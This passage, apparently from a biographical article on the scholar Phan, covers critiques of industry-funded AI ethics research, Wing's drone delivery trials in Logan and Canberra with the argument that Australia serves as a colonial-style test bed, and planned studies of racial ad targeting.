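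Chapters on particular fields extend the argument beyond technology companies. Michael Richardson argues that a focus on ethics protects researchers who work with defence departments from questions about killing, and helps justify autonomous weapons. Tsvetelina Hristova and Liam Magee study the committees that write international technical standards, where middle-sized countries treat ethics as something they can export.

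Phan and the technology scholar Jathan Sadowski interviewed Meredith Whittaker, who worked at Google from 2006 to 2019 and co-founded the AI Now Institute at New York University. Whittaker says that Google commonly funded friendly academics, and that its policy staff helped shape papers and then put the findings in executives' speeches, for instance to the European Commission.

According to Whittaker, NYU's engineering school said in early 2021 that AI Now did not fit its strategy, and later that year the university told AI Now that it would take the institute's gift money, more than $4 million. Whittaker infers that the school wanted funding from companies such as Amazon and Meta and that AI Now was an obstacle to getting it. The interview does not include NYU's side.

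During the interview, Phan asks whether creating jobs for others can become an alibi for accepting "morally compromised funding". Whittaker answers that an academic in this position is a boss, or at best a middle manager who has to keep the university happy by bringing in money. Phan says that both interviewers work in "AI for social good"-type centres and would have no work if they did not present themselves this way.

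Goldenfein's interview with Lilly Irani, Alex Hanna and J. Khadijah Abdurahman is about refusing to take part. They all withdrew from a conference at the University of California, Los Angeles, in November 2021 after Abdurahman pointed out that the Charles Koch Foundation had given the host institute $4 million. Goldenfein had considered using the panel to talk about the funding instead, worried that the withdrawal of a little-known scholar would mean nothing. Irani found the decision easy, partly because of job security. Cath and Keyes likewise ask who is in a position to refuse, since research on AI ethics outside the large companies is increasingly precarious. They add that accepting the money is also risky, especially for junior academics, who are less able than senior ones to survive the damage to their reputations.

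### Objections and replies

The term "ethics bashing" comes from the legal scholar Elettra Bietti. In *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, Bietti (2020) accepts that companies use ethics to avoid regulation, but objects that this has led critics to trivialise ethics and moral philosophy. Bietti defends ethics as a form of inquiry aimed at a better world, which does not belong to company ethics boards and goes beyond what they do. Phan and colleagues reply that many people would not object to ethics in this sense, and that the problem is "what ethics has become". They thereby concede a good deal to Bietti. Anyone who complains that an ethics board does too little needs some idea of what it should do, and working that out is moral philosophy.

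A further objection is that neither the theory nor the personal accounts measure how far funding changes findings. If Cath is right that companies choose researchers whose views already suit them, comparing what academics published before and after accepting a company's grant would show no effect, because each would write much the same in both periods. The influence would appear in the field as a whole, as funded topics grew and others shrank. Detecting it would require records of the proposals companies rejected as well as those they funded.

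The alternatives to industry money have problems too. In a passage that Parviainen quotes, the article describes a position that lets researchers criticise technology companies "while properly resourced" and gives the reputational benefit to "Big Capital, but not Big Tech". This presumably means support from foundations and other wealthy donors. According to Day, in *Economies of Virtue*, members of the Data Ethics Club, a reading group that discussed the article, doubted that "untainted" money exists. The Koch episode supports that doubt. The members suggested that researchers should be clear about how their employers and funders affect their work, which the anthology's editors had evidently tried to do. They also observed that some ethics research costs nothing beyond a salary, so philosophers may need industry money less than computer scientists do.

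Some members of the group doubted that critics inside a company could achieve meaningful change. But Day also records that the paper that led to Gebru's dismissal came from inside Google. Gebru was likewise working at Microsoft Research when *Gender Shades* (2018), written with Joy Buolamwini, found that face analysis systems from Microsoft and other companies were least accurate for darker-skinned women. Stanford HAI's *Inescapable Logics and Unresolvable Tensions* describes interviews with "ethics owners", the staff responsible for ethics across a company. The researchers call the tensions in these jobs unresolvable but suggest ways to improve the companies' practices.

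Whittaker's time at Google supports staying inside for a different reason, that insiders can change a company's conduct by organising as workers rather than by advising on ethics. Google had tolerated Whittaker's warnings about AI for years, but it gave up Project Maven, a Pentagon contract for software to analyse drone footage, after thousands of employees signed Whittaker's open letter against it in 2018.

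### Diversity programmes

Phan also uses Gebru's dismissal to criticise diversity programmes in technology firms. When Liminal asked whether a more diverse industry would produce better technology, Phan answered "No. lol." Phan argues that rule by technical experts threatens marginalised people, and that diversity programmes make this rule look legitimate instead of challenging it. Phan takes the argument from the feminist scholar Sara Ahmed, who holds that organisations use diversity to add to their own value rather than to reform themselves. Google had presented Gebru's team as proof of its inclusive practice until Gebru exposed a problem.

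Phan's other examples in the interview are awards. The weapons manufacturer Lockheed Martin, which had revenue of $65 billion in 2020, sponsored the Women in AI awards, and Phan argues that the arms industry benefits no matter who wins. Phan compares the awards with the Oscars, which the studio head Louis B. Mayer established to discourage film workers from forming unions. Phan suggests that in both cases competition for prizes undermines solidarity. But Phan denies being "an enemy of diversity", says that people are entitled to seek recognition for their work, and admits to being "probably far too cynical".

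In 2021, Phan had given Pro Bono News the more concrete example of Robodebt, an Australian government scheme that used automated income calculations to demand repayments from people on welfare, many of whom owed nothing. In Stefanoff's *The future of ethical AI* (2021), Phan says a team entirely of women of colour would have built a system that did "the same job", because the government's approach to the poor was punitive. Phan asks, "Diversity and inclusion into what?", and thinks programmers have less power than people suppose.

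Robodebt is a good example for Phan's argument because its main fault was a policy decision. Facial recognition is a harder case, since its unequal error rates were partly a technical fault, and two Black women exposed it. A company with more people like them on its staff might have found the fault before selling the product. Phan could answer that a system that recognises everyone equally well is also better at tracking everyone. But Gebru's case counts against a sweeping version of the argument, because even if Google valued her team for the sake of appearances, she used her post to criticise technology that mattered to the company.

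In the same interview, Phan places more hope in public pressure. Stefanoff reports Phan as saying that ordinary people's interest in AI can build support and funding for detailed work on how lawmakers should hold its owners accountable.

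## Technology trials, targeted advertising and the move to the Australian National University, 2021–2026

In October 2021, a month before the article on economies of virtue appeared, Phan and Goldenfein published a piece with Michael Richardson of the University of New South Wales, who also wrote a chapter of the ethics anthology. The piece was about Wing, a company owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, that was testing drone delivery of groceries, coffee and hot food on Australian suburbs. Wing had just celebrated 100,000 deliveries, and its two biggest trial sites were Canberra and Logan, a city just south of Brisbane in Queensland.

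### How the deliveries work

Monash University's *AI in the Street* describes how Wing's drone delivery works in Logan. A resident orders and pays in an app. Workers at a local base, which Wing calls a "nest", pack the order and attach it to a drone. The drone navigates by itself to the customer's house, lowers the package on a winch, releases it automatically and flies back to the nest. The average delivery takes about ten minutes, and the fastest took 2 minutes and 47 seconds from order to doorstep.

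Richardson, Goldenfein and Phan (2021), in *Privatising the sky*, point out that only the flight is autonomous. One pilot watches several drones at once and can take over or land any of them, and packers and maintenance staff have to keep up with the ten-minute average. The three expect this to put workers under pressure like that in Amazon's warehouses, and to affect rival companies without drones too. The warning is reasonable but rests on analogy, because the piece offers no evidence about conditions at Wing.

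Richardson and colleagues are more concerned about who will control the air above people's homes. Wing also supplies a flight-planning app, a system for identifying drones remotely and a service for managing drone traffic. They compare these products with Android, which is free to use but gives Google a commercial advantage. If other companies' drones had to use Wing's traffic system, Wing would gain from its competitors' business as well as its own.

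Most commercial flights needed explicit permission from Australia's Civil Aviation Safety Authority, under rules written mainly for aeroplanes. The federal government wanted to loosen these rules, encouraged by a Deloitte forecast that drones could be worth around $15 billion by 2040. Deliveries and e-commerce made up only about $600 million of that (4%). Powles and Smith (2022) reported in *When it comes to delivery drones, the government is selling us a pipe dream* that the infrastructure department had been quietly developing national delivery guidelines with industry before it asked for public comment. This fits the 2021 complaint that the basic question of whether people want delivery drones overhead at all was "completely off the table".

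The piece grew into *Testbed Australia*, a research project at the ADM+S Centre, with Phan as lead investigator and Goldenfein and Richardson on the team. It covers autonomous vehicles as well as drones. A test bed is a real place whose population tries out a technology before its wider release. The team studies which communities companies choose as test beds, what makes a landscape suitable and how government policy helps.

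### Filming in Logan

Logan, a city of about 380,000 people, has hosted Wing's trial since 2019. Phan's team first built a website where residents of the trial zones could contribute photographs, videos and anecdotes, and publicised it through an article in *The Conversation*, local radio and community Facebook groups. They then invited contributors to take part in a 13-minute film, *AI in the Street: Drone Observatory*, which Phan directed with the documentary maker Jeni Lee. The film is part of a wider project with similar "observatories" in Cambridge, Coventry, Edinburgh and London. It won the STEAM Award at the New Media Film Festival in Los Angeles in June 2025.

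People in the transcript in AI in the Street's *Logan Observatory* enjoyed the drones. Maz and Baz, brothers who have kept a grocery shop in Logan for 24 years, joined after Wing put up a display nearby. Their orders grew from a few loaves and a few litres of milk a week to vanloads, with three drops a day except on Sundays. Colleen and Stuart, who signed up early, order ice cream on camera and collect it before it melts. Participants describe ordering silicone sealant in the middle of a repair and a roast chicken when nobody felt like cooking. Visitors came to one house just to watch, and residents say they were proud that Logan led the world in something.

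Wing then replaced the small shops with Coles, one of Australia's two big supermarket chains, and the delivery platform DoorDash. Customers lost the sushi and kebabs they had liked, and Wing began to charge for delivery. Maz says the shopkeepers were "just guinea pigs" who helped persuade "the bean counters back in the US", and were usually the last to know about a change.

Maz objects to what happened when the test succeeded, and would evidently have been glad for it to continue. Michael, who has lived in Logan since 2022, has the more basic objection that nobody asked residents whether they wanted the drones. Michael would prefer better public transport and parks, and help with the housing crisis. Wing is a private company, so ending its trial would not by itself pay for any of these. The complaint about consent still applies, because neighbours under the flight path cannot opt out by deleting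 the app, as customers can.

The film is good evidence of how the change affected people who had built part of their business or routine around the service. It is weaker evidence of why Wing made the change. The shopkeepers suppose that extra depots and staff cost too much once the company had proved the idea. This is plausible, but Wing does not give its reasons in the film. The participants had responded to a call for stories about drones, so their views may be stronger than those of Logan residents in general. Some had never used the service, and one had barely heard of it.

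According to AI in the Street, Wing still operates in Logan, but many people avoid it because of the fee. One grocer says drones used to be everywhere and "now you don't see them". This account dates from around the end of Phan's time at Monash. Wing's biggest plans are now in the United States. In a statement in sUAS News, *Wing and Walmart name seven new markets for drone delivery service* (2026), the company reports well over one million commercial deliveries and plans to reach more than 40 million Americans from over 270 locations by 2027.

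### Australia as a colonial experiment

On 5 November 2025 Phan (2025) announced an open-access article connecting Wing's trial with the history of scientific testing in Australia. Phan's 2026 talks on the subject are titled "Testing-in-the-wild". Phan argues that people have justified experiments on Australian land and its inhabitants in much the same way since colonisation, by treating the country itself as an experiment. *Testing-in-the-wild* (Phan, 2026) traces this justification from the management of convicts in the nineteenth century through military weapons in the twentieth to drone delivery in the twenty-first.

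Phan's earlier conference paper, *Testbed Australia* (2024), gives the cases in more detail. It cites the convict settlement at Port Arthur in Tasmania, medical experiments on Aboriginal people in the central deserts, and British nuclear tests at the Montebello Islands, Emu Field and Maralinga. The recent cases are much milder. Spotify tested its Discover Weekly playlist in Australia, Tinder its Super Like, and Facebook a system of upvotes and downvotes. Phan also collects phrases that people have used to recommend the country for such trials, including "sandbox for innovation" and "petri dish".

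A test is useful to a company or an empire only if its results apply elsewhere, so the people tested have to resemble the people there. Phan argues that white Australians first served as proxies for whiteness and the British Empire, but that the country now appeals as a test site because its population is multicultural. On this view, a product that works in Logan, which has more than 230 cultural and language groups, has in effect been tested in many markets at once.

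The nuclear tests fit this account of proxies badly. Britain chose Maralinga because it treated Aboriginal country there as empty enough to contaminate, not because the people resembled Britons. Phan's other description of Australia, as a place that outsiders regard as "low risk", explains this case better, because it refers to harm that has few consequences for the experimenters. Australia's history includes test subjects chosen because they resembled a future market and others chosen because they were considered expendable. Port Arthur raises another difficulty. Its best-known innovation, a prison that kept convicts silent and isolated, was modelled on Pentonville in London, so Britain had already tried the method at home.

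In a commentary on the article, the media scholar Julia Velkova suggests two ways to extend it. One is to connect drone experiments with global logistics and militarism, and to follow how technologies move between military and commercial targets once an experiment ends. The other is to ask whether researchers could use test beds for their own experiments, with different aims. Phan's film is already a small example of this, since Phan used Wing's trial to find out something Wing had not set out to measure.

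### Commercial reasons and organised opposition

Companies also have ordinary reasons to test in Australia. In 2021, Phan and two colleagues observed that Canberra and Logan offered "clear and uncomplicated airspace" and flat, regular suburbs, which make it easier for a delivery drone to find a driveway. Australia is also a fairly small, mostly English-speaking market, so a failed playlist or dating feature there does limited damage to a global brand.

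Governments have also encouraged the trials. *Canberra*, a page from the Australian Capital Territory government, promotes the city as a good place to try new technologies because its people are highly educated and "technology savvy" and its government is progressive. Its examples include Wing, which had been testing in Australia since 2014. Logan has nearly the opposite reputation. AI in the Street describes it as among the most disadvantaged tenth of the country, and residents in the film suspect that Wing chose it for its poverty or its diversity. Since Wing used both cities, neither wealth nor disadvantage can be the whole explanation. The two cities have airspace, street layout and a single national aviation regulator in common.

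Trials in other countries also weaken the link to colonial history. Residents in the film remember that Wing was operating in Finland around the same time, and the observatory in Coventry, in the English Midlands, studied trials of autonomous vehicles. In *How Tech Trials Put Society to the Test* (2025), Noortje Marres draws on street tests of automated vehicles and police pilots of facial recognition to argue more generally that such trials turn society into a testing ground while removing the conditions for judging technology from the standpoint of social life. This argument fits Logan well without reference to the colony. Wing could count deliveries and minutes, but Phan and Lee had to go and ask about the effect on a corner shop.

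Amazon has taken the opposite route from Wing, testing its drones in the United States before a move that would bring them to Australia. Information Age's *Amazon’s delivery drones heading Down Under* (2026) reports that the company was recruiting someone to obtain Australian approvals for its drone service, which already operated in 12 American metropolitan areas. The job involves certifying the drones and getting permission to fly them beyond their operators' sight, which suggests that regulation strongly affects where a company can start.

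Phan's stated claim is about how people justify trials, so none of this refutes it. History could explain why Australian officials find it natural to offer their cities for experiments, even if Wing chose those cities for their airspace. To establish this, Phan would need evidence that the trials' promoters draw on the older idea of the colony as an experiment. The words "sandbox" and "petri dish" are close to that idea, but governments elsewhere use such words too. Phan told the Australian Academy of the Humanities that Australia's use as a test bed has "a lot to do with the racial diversity of the population", but this claim would need similar evidence from the companies. The residents' guesses about Wing do not show that diversity influenced its decision.

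In *Resisting technological inevitability*, the legal scholars Anna Zenz and Julia Powles (2024) argue that Wing advanced in Canberra by presenting drone delivery as inevitable and something to which society would adapt, and that failures of public governance helped it. According to DroneXL's *australian residents challenge drone delivery* (2024), drones appeared suddenly over people's homes when Wing began a trial in the Canberra suburb of Bonython in July 2018, and politicians who supported the company repeated the claim that drones were inevitable. Residents formed a group called Bonython Against Drones, and their campaign led to a parliamentary inquiry. Zenz and Powles conclude that citizens and public institutions disrupted Wing's plans, which until then had followed the textbook pattern of a technology company's expansion.

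Their account gives the people in the test a larger part than Phan's history does. Convicts at Port Arthur could not end the experiment by petitioning, while Bonython's residents organised and were heard. The residents' success supports Phan's view, given to ANU Reporter, that nothing about the present state of AI was inevitable, although people tend to think of technology as "something we can't undo because it already exists". But Wing's American expansion shows that resistance in one suburb need not stop a company from growing elsewhere. Phan wants researchers in the humanities to work with communities, inform policy and help people imagine alternatives.

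### The ANU lectureship and the Max Crawford Medal

Phan's Monash fellowship ended in August 2024. Phan probably joined ANU soon afterwards, and was a lecturer there by August 2025. Phan teaches and does research in the School of Sociology, specialising in science and technology studies. Phan also sits on the council of the Society for Social Studies of Science and on the Australian Academy of Science's national committee for the history and philosophy of science.

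In August 2025 the Australian Academy of the Humanities gave Phan the Max Crawford Medal, which it describes as the country's most prestigious award for early-career humanities scholars. The medal goes to someone whose published work contributes to public understanding of their discipline. The Academy cited Phan's research on race and gender in algorithmic culture, in which computer systems sort, rank and recommend things in everyday life. Phan called the award "extremely validating" when budget cuts were falling heavily on the humanities, and was proud that the Academy recognised feminist science and technology studies as nationally important.

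### Looking for racial targeting in Australia

Phan and Wark had argued that platforms can form racial groupings from behaviour, but their best evidence came from American advertising. Researchers in two funded studies are now looking for such targeting in Australia. The first study, *The Australian experience of automated advertising on digital platforms*, is an Australian Research Council Discovery project led by Nicholas Carah's team at the University of Queensland. Phan is a chief investigator, alongside the media scholar Mark Andrejevic, and the Academy dates the project to 2025–27.

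The second is Phan's own. The Australian Research Council's grant record, *Model minorities*, lists a Discovery Early Career Researcher Award (DECRA), a competitive fellowship worth A$523,302 that runs from January 2026 to December 2028. A "model minority" is a migrant group that others hold up as hard-working and successful, and the title is presumably also a pun on statistical models. Phan plans to study how platforms target and classify racially marginalised people in Australia and how those people experience it. The planned outputs include field guides, national workshops, creative works and public symposia. The council justifies the funding by noting that researchers overseas have found platforms letting others use their tools to discriminate, while little is known about the risk to Australian users.

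Both studies are collaborations with the Australian Internet Observatory, which invites people to donate their social media data. Donors might, for example, download their own records from a platform or let software save each advertisement they see. Donors can tell the researchers their background even where a platform does not record race.

Suppose 400 people of similar age in the same suburbs donate their data, and half of them are Vietnamese Australians. An advertisement for a rental flat reaches 10 of the 200 Vietnamese Australians and 40 of the other 200 donors. This gap, 5% against 20%, is very unlikely to be due to chance. No single donor could have noticed it, because people's records don't show the advertisements they never received, so researchers can detect the exclusion only by comparing many people.

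They would still have to work out the cause. The advertiser may have excluded certain users, or the platform's own system may have predicted that they would not click. The two groups may also differ in some way the researchers did not measure, such as how many already own a home. Donated records show who received an advertisement but usually not why. Searching through many advertisements also produces false alarms. If researchers tested 1,000 at the usual 5% threshold, about 50 would seem to favour one group even without any targeting.

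The method would miss people who do not donate, who may include those with the most reason to worry about surveillance or the least confidence in English. Small communities might supply too few donors for a reliable comparison. And if donors describe themselves in familiar categories, comparing those categories cannot reveal the groupings that interest Phan most, which match no existing racial group. To find these, researchers would have to group donors by the advertisements they received and then ask what the people in each group have in common.

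In 2025 ANU Reporter described the donation work with Carah's team as still to come, and Phan said there was no clear picture of how targeting discriminates in Australia. The Australian Research Council lists no results yet for the DECRA, which is in its first year.
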